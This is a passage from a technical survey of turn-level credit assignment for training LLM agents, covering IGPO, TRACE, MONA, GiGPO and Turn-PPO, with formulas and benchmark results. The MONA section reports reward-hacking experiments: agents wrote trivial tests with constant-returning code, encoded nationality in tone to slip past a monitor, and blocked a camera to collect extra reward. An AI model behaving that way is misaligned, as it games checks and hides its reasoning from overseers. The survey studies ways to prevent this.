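| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both (IGPO) | 48.9 | 60.2 |

The smaller model gained more, probably because it more often failed every attempt at a question. The 7B model's relative improvement over GRPO averaged 17.8% on questions that require several facts and 7.4% on simpler ones, as one would expect if the reward gives credit for partial progress.

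Wang and colleagues conclude from the middle row that information gain is not subject to reward hacking, since training on it alone did not collapse. This result is encouraging but doesn't rule out hacking. The text before the appended answer includes the model's own reasoning, so the model might raise the probability of the correct answer by listing many possible answers there, without finding any new evidence.

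IGPO's rewards don't satisfy the shaping rule either. Without normalisation, they add up to the total increase in $\ell$ before the answer turn, which the agent keeps even if its answer is wrong. Normalisation also makes the total depend on the number of turns, because it subtracts the group's average gain from each turn. A search that leaves $\ell$ unchanged therefore gets a penalty when the average is positive and a reward when it is negative.

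In addition, the potential changes as the model learns. *CIGPO* (2026) avoids this by measuring information gain with a frozen reference model.

IGPO depends heavily on the answer key. One training question asked for the author of *Childhood*, a title that several books share. When the model found Nathalie Sarraute, who did write a book of that name, it got a reward of −0.81 because the key listed someone else. GRPO would have marked her name wrong as well, but IGPO also penalised the search that found it. IGPO scored lower than GRPO on about 3.6% of test questions, and Wang and colleagues trace this mainly to ambiguous questions in the training data.

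### Progress at tool-call boundaries (TRACE)

A fixed increase in log-probability can mean very different amounts of progress. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, therefore reward the share of the remaining gap that a turn closes. A frozen copy of the starting model computes $\ell(S)$ before the first tool call and after each one. With a small constant $\epsilon=0.1$, the gap, the value and the credit for a turn are

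$$d(S)=-\ell(S)+\epsilon,\qquad V(S)=\log\frac{d(S_1)}{d(S)},\qquad \delta_k=V(S_{k+1})-V(S_k)=\log\frac{d(S_k)}{d(S_{k+1})}.$$

The log-ratio gives a reward of 0.04 for narrowing the gap from 5.2 to 5.0 and 0.69 for narrowing it from 0.4 to 0.2. Before normalisation, IGPO would give both turns 0.2. In single training runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, rewarding the log-ratio scored 35.5% on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard search questions over a fixed collection of documents, compared with 32.4% for rewarding the plain increase and 30.0% for GRPO without turn rewards.

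The one-step credits add up to $V$ at the end of the search, so useless searches cannot increase the total. But as with IGPO, the agent keeps that total even after a wrong answer, so the full shaping guarantee doesn't hold.

One-step credit also misses delayed effects. A search may return only a list of links, and the answer becomes predictable once the agent opens one of them. TRACE therefore gives each turn a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two turns, with weights proportional to 1, 0.8 and 0.64. Suppose opening a page shrinks the gap from 4 to 1, which earns a credit of 1.39, and the turns around it leave the gap unchanged. Opening the page then gets 0.57, the search before it gets 0.45, and the turn before that gets 0.36, even if it didn't help. The longest window that Tao and colleagues tried lowered the score to 28.9%, slightly below GRPO's.

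The final advantage is GRPO's outcome advantage plus 0.2 times the turn credit, which includes a further share of the outcome for the last few turns. The agents trained on synthetic questions with up to 60 tool calls. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on BrowseComp-Plus and the average over four search benchmarks:

| Model | BrowseComp-Plus, GRPO | BrowseComp-Plus, TRACE | Average, GRPO | Average, TRACE |
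|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.0 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.4 | 42.6 | 32.5 | 38.1 |

GSPO, a variant of GRPO with one importance ratio per episode, reached 39.7% on BrowseComp-Plus with the larger model and without turn rewards. This roughly halves TRACE's lead on that benchmark.

IGPO and TRACE give credit for partial evidence that the hand-written rules miss, but neither paper compares its method with MT-GRPO. Both methods need a short, known answer. Tao and colleagues doubt that the approach would work for a coding agent whose correct output is a patch to several files, and suggest measuring progress by running the code instead.

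## Rewarding a step without its later consequences (MONA)

MT-GRPO gives the search turn some credit for the answer that follows it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that such credit can teach an agent to set up a cheat in one turn and gain reward from it in a later one. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, gives each step only its own reward. That reward can include an overseer's (a person's or another model's) judgement of how useful the step will be later. A step is one turn in their language-model tasks and one move in their grid game.

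µCode also ignores later rewards, on the grounds that code doesn't need them. MONA ignores them because they may be wrong, and an agent that plans several turns ahead has more ways to exploit a wrong reward.

### What the update leaves out

Let $r_k=r_k^I+r_k^A$ be the reward for turn $k$, where $r_k^I$ is what the environment pays immediately and $r_k^A$ is the overseer's approval. If ordinary training uses the same rewards without a discount, its gradient has two parts:

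$$\nabla_\theta J=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k r_k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(l_k\mid S_k)\Big]}_{\text{MONA's update}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k\Big(\sum_{j>k}r_j\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(l_k\mid S_k)\Big]}_{\text{credit for later turns}}.$$

MONA drops the policy-gradient terms that credit a turn with rewards from later turns. In a two-turn episode, the only such term is $r_2\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(l_1\mid S_1)$, which makes a first response more likely when the second one scores well. The software splits each finished episode into one-turn episodes, adds the approval reward and runs an ordinary policy-gradient update. Kevin's greedy scheme splits episodes the same way but doesn't add an approval reward.

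Setting $\lambda=0$ in GAE still lets later rewards affect the current turn's advantage, because the advantage includes the critic's forecast for the next state, and the critic is trained on later rewards. MONA instead takes this forecast from the overseer, who must not base it on how the episode turned out.

In the debugging example, an outcome reward without approval would give the first turn no reward in any of the four episodes. Suppose an overseer reads the opening programs and correctly estimates the chance of success at 0.7 for the program that B and D share and 0.3 for those of A and C. After subtracting the average of 0.5, the shared opening gets +0.2 in both episodes, and the other two get −0.2. These are the true advantages, and luck in later turns cannot change them, but any error in the overseer's estimates would make them less accurate.

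### Writing tests and then code

The first experiment models a project whose developer can't check the final code and relies on the agent's own tests. In turn 1, Gemini 1.5 Flash reads a short Python problem and writes ten tests. In turn 2, it writes a solution. A second, fixed copy of the model scores the tests for valid inputs and correct expected outputs, but isn't instructed to check how much of the problem they cover. The solution's score is the share of the agent's tests it passes, minus 0.002 per character. The test score counts a tenth as much as the code score.

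Gemini could already solve such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues prompted it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They trained on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation, using separate, reliable tests to check whether the code worked. They ran each method ten times with identical rewards.

Ordinary training earned more of the reward it optimised, but MONA's code did better on the reliable tests. When asked to sort a list after about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its solution returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's solution did sort the list. Later in training, the ordinary agent usually repeated one test and wrote a solution that returned a constant.

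Invented numbers show how it learned this. They leave out the penalty for length:

| Tests in turn 1 | Test reward | Code reward in turn 2 | Turn 1's credit, ordinary training | Turn 1's credit, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

Under ordinary training, the first episodes with easy tests score well in turn 2, which makes the model more likely to write easy tests in turn 1. The model then sees easy tests more often and learns to write code that does just enough to pass them, which further increases the reward for writing easy tests. Models trained with MONA also tried this cheat during training, and MONA would also reward code that merely passes an easy test in turn 2. But MONA does not use that reward to train turn 1, so it does not reinforce writing easy tests to score better later.

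The table assumes that the overseer slightly prefers thorough tests. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, a podcast interview with one of MONA's developers, Filan (2025) asked what would happen if trivial and thorough tests scored the same. MONA would then favour neither, and the result would depend on which kind the model already tended to write. A strict correctness score might even favour trivial tests, because they are harder to get wrong. On a problem about capitalising words, for example, MONA's agent tested whole sentences and made mistakes in the expected outputs.

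Lindner replied that the scoring model probably gave some weight to coverage despite its instructions, much as a person would find it odd to see ten copies of one test. The team never tried a reward for correctness alone. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that a weak preference for honest work can be enough once later rewards no longer outweigh it.

### Hiding nationality in a loan summary

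In the second experiment, the agent summarises a loan application in turn 1, then accepts or rejects it in turn 2, seeing only the summary. The applicants are English or Welsh. In this artificial data, nationality always predicts the correct decision, while comparing income with expenses predicts it 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any hint of nationality in the summary. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

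The agent given ordinary training scored well above 0.4, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. To see why, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application, and this agent's score dropped sharply. It had learned to describe the same finances in a more doubtful tone for English applicants and to use that tone when deciding. MONA's agent scored about 0.4, and the change hardly affected it. These results held over five runs per method.

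The monitor's penalty does not explain the hidden code. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in the tone. They suspect that Gemini avoided the subject before this training. *Do models say what they learn?* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a similar loan task also relied on nationality and rarely mentioned it.

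Under MONA, turn 2 can still learn to use nationality if a summary happens to contain traces of it, because using them would earn more reward. Lindner guessed that with stronger training the agent might find such traces. MONA also never rewards turn 1 for including useful facts. The summaries were good partly because the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so the agent could repeat nearly everything. Lindner expected worse decisions with long applications and short summaries.

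Both methods received the same feedback in these two tasks, so the tasks isolate the effect of the missing gradient term. But the researchers designed the tasks to make cheating easy to observe. In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude. The agents tried several ways of colluding, then settled on the same competitive bidding as under MONA, so the experiment could not show a benefit from MONA.

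### Blocking the camera

The third experiment allows longer plans. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid and is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward and each move subtracts 0.01, with a limit of 50 moves. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

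Farquhar and colleagues imitated an overseer by computing a policy that delivers one box and stops. The approval for a move is the reward that this policy would collect from the resulting position. Blocking the camera earns no extra approval, because the policy would never use the opportunity to deliver a second box.

With rewards cut off after one move, the agent learned to deliver a single box. The researchers then increased the number of moves it optimised over before approval replaced the later rewards. Beyond a certain number, it began to block the camera, first from positions where the cheat took few moves and eventually from all of them. When they changed the environment so that blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could optimise over more moves without cheating.

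*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) calculates exact rates from the data the team had released for a neural network trained with PPO. Under ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes. Under MONA, it cheated in no episodes and delivered one box as intended in 99.9% of them. These rates confirm the published contrast but do not come from a new training run.

Policies trained with MONA might have avoided the cheat only because they never encountered it. The team therefore also started PPO from a policy that always blocked the camera. With MONA, the policy unlearned the cheat in all three trials, about as quickly as a policy trained from scratch had learned the intended behaviour. This is good evidence that the change in reward matters, at least when approval is accurate.

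### When approval is poor

Without later rewards, an agent can learn to prepare for a later turn only if the overseer recognizes the value of preparing. In the earlier example of a bug that shows up only in a log file, guessing is worth 0.36. If the overseer knows that reading the log is worth 0.9 and gives it that much approval, the agent learns to read it. If the overseer values reading the log at only 0.3, the agent learns to guess, and later successful repairs won't correct the mistake. This may be why first-turn kernels got worse when Liu and colleagues set the discount to 0 without adding approval.

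But an overseer doesn't have to be as good as the agent. Suppose the approval is the expected later reward if an expert took over after the agent's action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that perfectly maximises immediate reward plus approval gets at least the expert's expected return from every state, because it could always have copied the expert's action. This result is about measured reward, which may still differ from what the designers want.

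Random errors in approval did less damage in the grid game than Lindner had expected. The agent had to optimise over more moves to become competent, which narrowed but did not eliminate the range in which it did the task without cheating. Lindner recalled that range as roughly 5 to 15 moves for one noisy overseer. Systematic errors are more worrying, because an overseer might consistently favour the first move of a cheat.

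Heath tested an overseer that has to learn its judgements. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely a move was to belong to intended behaviour or to cheating, and the difference between their estimates was used as the approval. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Since it usually failed, the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had a single run. Longer training could improve the agent or bring the cheating back.

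Even accurate approval may exclude some very good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players at first thought was a blunder. An overseer who shared that view would have trained the program not to play it. Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted the example because commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggested training a Go program on a good amateur's judgement to measure how far it could surpass its overseer. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the models of the time because they thought developers could still detect and fix those models' cheating.

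### Approval that lets outcomes back in

Checking what happens next to improve approval can bring back the behavior MONA is meant to prevent. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it make the decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because the frozen model responded to the tone. Using MURPHY's practice of scoring a program by its later repairs would also make approval depend on later outcomes.

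Later outcomes can also affect the reward through a forecast. If traders in a prediction market noticed the hidden signal, they would correctly predict a high score for the summary, and an overseer who trusted the market would reward it. Filan pointed out that MONA is safe if the overseer can't foresee the high reward, or foresees it and understands that the method is bad. The danger is an overseer who foresees the reward but not how the agent will get it. Lindner agreed but thought this unlikely for a person who judges a plan by thinking it through.

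The overseer can still see some results of an action before judging it. In the comments on *MONA*, a blog post he wrote about the method with Farquhar and Lindner, Rohin Shah recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of a computer action, such as the page that opens after a click. He considered this mostly safe and useful for avoiding simple mistakes. The equivalent for a debugging agent would be to show the overseer the test report for the current program, but not whether a later repair succeeded.

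### Where a step ends

MONA does not prevent a cheat that fits into one step. In turn 2 of the coding task, some agents listed their own test inputs and returned the expected output for each, without solving the problem. The length penalty discouraged this, since 300 extra characters reduced the reward by 0.6, but that penalty is separate from MONA. An agent can also write a misleading explanation that makes its current action look good to the overseer.

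Whether a cheat takes one step or several depends on how the designer divides the task into steps. If the agent wrote its tests and code in a single response, one reward would cover both, and MONA would reinforce trivial tests just as ordinary training does. Splitting the work into smaller steps prevents this but leaves more of the planning to the overseer. Lindner advised choosing the longest step in which the model could not do catastrophic or irreversible harm, for example an hour of research instead of a day. This requires estimating what the model could do in an hour.

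A longer horizon can produce a worse agent. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that considers one step chooses the first path, which totals 91. An agent that considers two steps compares −9 with 9 and chooses the second path, which totals −91. Because of such cases, Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a shorter horizon always rules out longer cheats. An agent may take the first step of a longer cheat because that step looks useful for another reason, and then need only a short plan to finish it.

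## Comparing different actions taken from the same state (GiGPO)

GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization) compares a turn with other turns that started from the same state. It counts later rewards toward a turn's credit, whereas MONA ignores them so that luck in later turns doesn't affect that credit. MURPHY makes a similar comparison by generating eight repairs of each failed program. GiGPO avoids generating these extra attempts by using states that several episodes happened to pass through.

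*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested GiGPO on two benchmarks. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household, the agent has up to 50 turns to complete a chore, such as heating an egg and putting it on the countertop. In WebShop, a simulated online store, it has up to 15 turns to find and buy a product that fits a description.

### Finding repeated states

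The model makes eight attempts at each task, all starting from the same state. Many of them later reach the same page of search results or the same kitchen sink. An agent that loops also revisits states within a single attempt.

Let $o_{i,k}$ be the environment's state before turn $k$ of episode $i$, for example the page on the screen. GiGPO computes a discounted return for every turn and groups the turns by state:

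$$G_{i,k}=\sum_{j\ge k}\gamma^{\,j-k}r_{i,j},\qquad \mathcal G(o)=\{(i,k):\,o_{i,k}=o\}.$$

The discount $\gamma$ is 0.95 per turn. Each turn then gets a step-level advantage within its group, which GiGPO adds to the episode's advantage:

$$\hat A^S_{i,k}=\frac{G_{i,k}-\operatorname{mean}_{\mathcal G(o_{i,k})}G}{F},\qquad \hat A_{i,k}=\hat A^E_i+\omega\,\hat A^S_{i,k}.$$

Here $\hat A^E_i$ is GRPO's advantage for the whole episode. The divisor $F$ is either the group's standard deviation or 1. Feng and colleagues set the weight $\omega$ to 1 without tuning it. The objective clips importance ratios as GRPO does, but gives every turn the same weight.

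The paper illustrates this with two WebShop attempts that reach the same page of search results. In the first, the agent clicks the second item, which is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and buys it. In the second, it clicks through to the next page and never finds the product. If the purchase takes one click after the right item and earns a reward of 1, then with $F=1$ the three clicks on the results page get:

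| Click | Discounted return | Step-level advantage |
|---|---|---|
| First item (right) | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Second item (wrong) | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.60 |

GRPO would give both clicks in the successful attempt the same advantage. GiGPO ranks all three clicks correctly, but the click on the wrong item still gets a positive advantage, not much below that of the click on the right one. These two advantages differ only because the detour delayed the purchase by two turns, so the reward is discounted more for the wrong click.

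### The debugging example

Take the latest program and its test report as the state. All four attempts share the starting state, and B and D share another after their identical first programs. Assume for now that no other states match. Without a discount and with $F=1$, GiGPO gives:

| Turn | Episode-level | Step-level | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, turn 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| A, turns 2 and 3 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
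| B, turn 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| B, turn 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| B, turn 3 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| C, turn 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| C, turns 2 and 3 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| D, turn 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D, turn 2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

The opening that B and D share gets −1 in one episode and +1 in the other. These cancel exactly because every turn has the same weight, whereas GRPO's division by episode length left a small net update. But A's useless opening still gets +1. The step-level group for the first turn contains all four attempts, so it only repeats the comparison between episodes.

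GiGPO adds information at the second turn. B and D started that turn with the same code and the same test report, so the difference between their scores cannot come from their starting state.

### The bias from comparing across states

Li and colleagues derive what goes wrong without a shared state in their paper on RTPO. Take a group of $n$ attempts and leave out the division by the standard deviation. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

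$$\hat A_i=R_i-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}R_j=\frac{n-1}{n}R_i-\frac1n\sum_{j\ne i}R_j.$$

Now average over everything that can follow response $l$ in state $S$. The attempt's own return averages $Q(S,l)$. If the other attempts also passed through $S$, their returns average $V(S)$, and

$$\mathbb E[\hat A_i\mid S,l]=\frac{n-1}{n}\big(Q(S,l)-V(S)\big)=\frac{n-1}{n}A(S,l).$$

This is the true advantage, slightly shrunk because the group's mean includes the attempt's own return. If the other attempts may have gone anywhere, their returns average $\mu_R$, the policy's average on the task, and the result is

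$$\mathbb E[\hat A_i\mid S,l]=\frac{n-1}{n}A(S,l)+\underbrace{\frac{n-1}{n}\big(V(S)-\mu_R\big)}_{\text{bias}}.$$

The bias is the "state already reached" term from the earlier breakdown of an episode's advantage, and it does not depend on the response.

B's second program has a true advantage of −0.1 in a state worth 0.7, when the average attempt is worth 0.5. Comparing it with all four attempts gives an average estimate of ¾ × (−0.1 + 0.2) = +0.075. Comparing it with one other attempt from the same state gives an average of ½ × (−0.1) = −0.05, which has the right sign. GiGPO adds the two and gets +0.025, so the bias is smaller but the sign is still wrong. In very large groups, the two parts would be +0.1 and −0.1, for a total of 0.

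As with GRPO, this bias only adds noise to the plain gradient, which matters most in states that few episodes reach.

### Results on ALFWorld and WebShop

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
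| Untrained | 4.1 | 5.2 | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| PPO with a critic | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, $F$ = standard deviation | 86.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| GiGPO, $F=1$ | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

GiGPO still outperformed GRPO when Fan and Liu (2026) reran both methods on the 1.5B model in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. GiGPO completed 85.5% of ALFWorld tasks to GRPO's 75.8%, and 67.6% of WebShop tasks to GRPO's 56.8%. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on newer models in the AdaStep experiments. With Qwen3-1.7B, both completed 71.1% of ALFWorld tasks, but GiGPO completed 64.6% of WebShop tasks to GRPO's 38.8%. With Qwen3-4B, GiGPO did better on both benchmarks.

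In each training iteration, GiGPO spends 0.01 seconds finding the groups and 0.53 seconds computing the step-level advantages. Everything else takes about 363 seconds, so these two steps add roughly 0.15%. The paper reports less than 0.002%, apparently because it added a percent sign to the fraction 0.0015 without multiplying by 100.

Feng and colleagues also removed each part of the advantage separately. Without the step-level part, scores fell most on WebShop and the harder ALFWorld tasks, such as placing two objects. Without the episode-level part, scores fell substantially on every task. One likely reason is that, without it, a turn in a state that occurs only once gets no training signal.

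*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found much less need for the episode-level part. With step-level advantages alone, its 1.5B model completed 90.9% of ALFWorld tasks and 73.2% of WebShop tasks, compared with 90.2% and 66.5% for full GiGPO. The WebShop runs allowed 30 turns instead of 15, but that can't explain the ALFWorld result. Whether to keep the biased part of the sum is therefore an open question.

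### The same page with a different history

In the WebShop example, the agent's second visit to the results page differed slightly from its first, because it had already found that the second item was wrong. GiGPO ignores this difference when it forms groups, but the difference can still affect the model's next action because the prompt includes the last two observations and actions.

The debugging example has the same problem if B resubmits its program unchanged. B then sees the same code and test report in turn 3 as in turn 2, so GiGPO puts both turns in one group with D's second turn. But B has only one try left in turn 3, and its chance of success is 0.6 instead of 0.7. Matching can also miss differences that aren't in the visible text, which RTPO addresses by replaying turns.

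HGPO (He et al.) compares each turn within several groups. The first group requires only the same current state, the second also requires the same previous state, and so on. HGPO averages the resulting advantages, giving more weight to the stricter groups, which allow fairer comparisons but contain fewer turns. With a memory of four earlier states, only 19% of ALFWorld turns and 9% of WebShop turns had a match for the whole remembered history, and training on those turns alone failed.

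HGPO helped the 1.5B model more than the 7B model. On the 7B model, its average lead over GiGPO was 0.7 points with a memory of two states and 0.1 points with a memory of four. He et al. suggest that weaker models wander more and therefore reach the same state by more routes.

### Different scores for the same action

Even when histories are identical, GiGPO scores an action by the one return that happened to follow it. In an ALFWorld task from the AdaStep paper, the agent had to put a cooled pot on the stove. In four episodes of one group, it washed the pot in the sink, which does not cool it. One of those episodes later succeeded. GiGPO gave washing the pot a score of +4.13 in that episode and −0.74 in each of the other three.

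AdaStep multiplies the step-level advantage by a weight for each state:

$$w(o)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_a[Q(o,a)]}{\operatorname{Var}_a[Q(o,a)]+\mathbb E_a[\operatorname{Var}(G\mid o,a)]}.$$

The numerator measures how much the expected return differs between actions. The second term in the denominator measures how much returns vary after the same action. The weight is 1 if the choice of action explains all the variation and 0 if later chance explains all of it. Wang and colleagues prove that this weight minimises the expected squared error of the estimate, assuming the returns in a group are independent samples. For the pot, the total advantages shrank to +0.86 and −0.56.

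This matters more as training progresses. Near the end of Feng and colleagues' ALFWorld run, most groups had six to eight members, which suggests that all eight attempts were following similar routes. If they all take the same action in a state, the differences between their returns give no information about that action, but GiGPO still computes advantages from them.

AdaStep needs at least two different actions in a group and at least two returns for each. B's and D's second programs provide only one return each, so AdaStep would default to a weight of 1, which changes nothing. AdaStep's success rates were 0.5 to 9.4 percentage points higher than GiGPO's across three models and three benchmarks.

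### States that occur only once

When a state occurs only once, its group contains a single turn, so the group's mean return equals that turn's return and the step-level advantage is zero. If no state recurs, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. States are unlikely to recur in tasks where the environment returns long and varied text, such as the test logs a coding agent receives.

Having no match is less common in ALFWorld, though the published figures seem to conflict. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30% to 36% of turns have no match, while He and colleagues found a match for 97%. Fang and colleagues may have counted groups instead of turns. Feng and colleagues found that just under 35% of groups had a single member, and these groups hold a much smaller share of the turns because each contains only one.

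Fang and colleagues' method, ProxMO, replaces exact matching with a weighted average over all attempts at the task, including the one being scored:

$$\hat A^S_i=G_i-\sum_j w_{ij}G_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\operatorname{sim}(o_i,o_j)/\tau)}{\sum_m\exp(\operatorname{sim}(o_i,o_m)/\tau)}.$$

The similarity score compares the words in two states and counts rare words more heavily. As written, the formula compares states at the same turn number. A low temperature $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the most similar states, and a high one spreads it evenly, which brings back the average over all attempts. Fang and colleagues use $\tau = 0.1$.

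After turn 1 of the debugging example, A and C each have a program that fails every test. Neither state has an exact match, but ProxMO can still compare A's second program mainly with C's.

The price is a milder form of the bias from comparing across states. Repeating the derivation with these weights gives

$$\mathbb E[\hat A^S_i\mid o_i,a_i]=(1-w_{ii})\,A(o_i,a_i)+\sum_{j\ne i}w_{ij}\big(V(o_i)-V(o_j)\big).$$

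The last sum is small only if similarly worded texts have similar chances of success, but two programs that differ by one character can have very different chances.

The formula also helps less with very unusual states, because the average includes the turn's own return. If the other seven attempts all have a similarity of 0.8 to the current state, the turn's own return gets 51% of the weight, and the step-level advantage shrinks by about half. At a similarity of 0.5, the turn's own return gets 95% of the weight, and the advantage nearly disappears.

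ProxMO also adjusts the episode-level advantage for task difficulty, giving more weight to rare successes and less to rare failures. With the published settings, this changes an advantage by at most 2.3%. Fang and colleagues report that removing the adjustment lowered scores on all types of ALFWorld tasks, which is surprising for such a small change. Removing the similarity weighting lowered scores more. ProxMO adds about 1% to GRPO's training time.

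### Credit for reaching a better state

Fan and Liu's method, ProGPO, keeps strict matching for comparing actions and finds a second source of credit for turns without a match. It estimates the value of a state as the average discounted return of the turns that started there, then credits a turn with the change in value:

$$\hat A^{\text{trans}}_k=\hat V(o_{k+1})-\hat V(o_k).$$

This resembles GAE at $\lambda=0$, with averages from the current batch in place of a critic. Without a discount, the state after the opening that B and D share has an estimated value of 0.5, the same as the starting state. So the opening's transition credit is 0 in both episodes, instead of −1 in one and +1 in the other.

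Averages over two or three episodes are unreliable. ProGPO therefore also uses returns from states that the model represents similarly, and combines estimates based on shorter and longer histories, giving more weight to estimates from larger groups with less varied returns. At the end of training on ALFWorld, the success rate during training was 87.5% with plain transition credit and 96.9% with both additions.

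Without transition credit, 34% of WebShop turns and 45% of ALFWorld turns had no signal, either because they had no match or because all their matches had the same return. With it, 22% and 33% still had none. *Back to the Definition* (2026) also rewards the change in value. It joins the episodes into a graph of states and reports better results than GiGPO.

### Predicting the next observation

Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TAPO*, leave the advantage formula alone. Policy-gradient training masks the environment's replies, but TAPO uses them in a separate update, by default after every fourth policy update. The model sees the current observation and the action it took, and learns to predict the next observation $o_{k+1}$ by minimising

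$$L=-\mathbb E\big[\log p_\theta(o_{k+1}\mid o_k,a_k)\big].$$

The extra training needs no new episodes, and failed episodes are as useful for it as successful ones because the environment's reply is correct either way.

With the 1.5B model on WebShop, TAPO raised GRPO's success rate from 56.8% to 66.2%, nearly as high as GiGPO's 67.4%. Learning to predict what a click does therefore helped about as much there as assigning credit to clicks more accurately. On ALFWorld, TAPO raised GRPO only to 76.4%, well short of GiGPO. Stopping the prediction updates after 40 steps cut the WebShop score to 61.8%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was slightly lower with TAPO (56.5%) than with GRPO alone (57.9%).

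### How much the follow-ups gain

Four of the follow-ups report results for the same 1.5B model, each with its own GiGPO baseline:

| Method | ALFWorld, GiGPO | ALFWorld, new method | WebShop, GiGPO | WebShop, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGPO, memory of two | 90.2 | 92.8 | 66.5 | 71.5 |
| ProxMO | 85.2 | 90.6 | 62.3 | 67.1 |
| ProGPO | 85.5 | 90.1 | 67.6 | 71.5 |
| TAPO added to GiGPO | 86.7 | 88.4 | 67.4 | 71.7 |

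TAPO's baseline scores match Feng and colleagues' published ones to the decimal, so the TAPO comparison probably does not use new GiGPO runs. All four methods gain 4 to 5 points on WebShop, although they change quite different things. The reported standard deviations between WebShop runs are about 2 to 4.5 points, and each average covers only three runs. GiGPO's score also depends on settings other than the credit rule. When He and colleagues let the model see four earlier turns instead of two, GiGPO's WebShop score rose from 66.5% to 73.2%, a larger gain than any in the table.

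## The turn as the unit of credit and of correction (Turn-PPO and SORL)

GiGPO can compare actions only in states that several turns share, whereas a critic can estimate the value of a state that occurs just once. RLEF's critic already estimated one value per turn. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends this by treating the whole response as one action throughout PPO, with a single value, advantage and importance ratio.

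### One value and one advantage per response

Most PPO software treats each token as an action. For an agent, most tokens add only themselves to the state, but the last token of a response also brings in a whole web page or test report. Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that a critic trained on both kinds of step drifts towards an average prediction, which makes the advantages less accurate. Turn-PPO's critic predicts only at the last token before each response, so every step leads from one complete history to the next. GAE then runs over turns instead of tokens.

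Suppose the critic predicts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 before the three turns of attempt A in the debugging example. With no discount and $\lambda=0$, the advantages are 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 and 1 − 0.7 = +0.3. A's useless first turn now gets a penalty, even though the attempt succeeded. But the critic's last prediction is too high, because the chance of success we assumed before turn 3 was 0.4. This error moves 0.3 of the credit from the repair that worked to the partial repair before it.

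Li, Zhou and colleagues found that $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.9$ worked best. At these settings, A's turns get +0.39, +0.66 and +0.30. The opening turn again gets credit for the later recovery because $\lambda$ is high.

Token-level PPO can't use these settings because the factor $\gamma\lambda=0.891$ applies once per step. The weight is still 0.63 after four turns but only about 0.00001 after 100 tokens. Li, Zhou and colleagues therefore had to keep both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ at 1 in token-level PPO.

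Turn-PPO also multiplies the token ratios of a response into one ratio and clips the response as a whole. With the usual upper limit of 1.2, a 300-token response reaches the limit once its tokens have become about 0.06% more likely on average. Turn-PPO clipped much more often than token-level PPO. Li, Zhou and colleagues think this stabilizes training, because it skips turns whose probability has changed a lot. It also means many turns contribute nothing to an update.

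### Results on WebShop and Sokoban

The table gives average rewards, which are on different scales in the two environments:

| Environment and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
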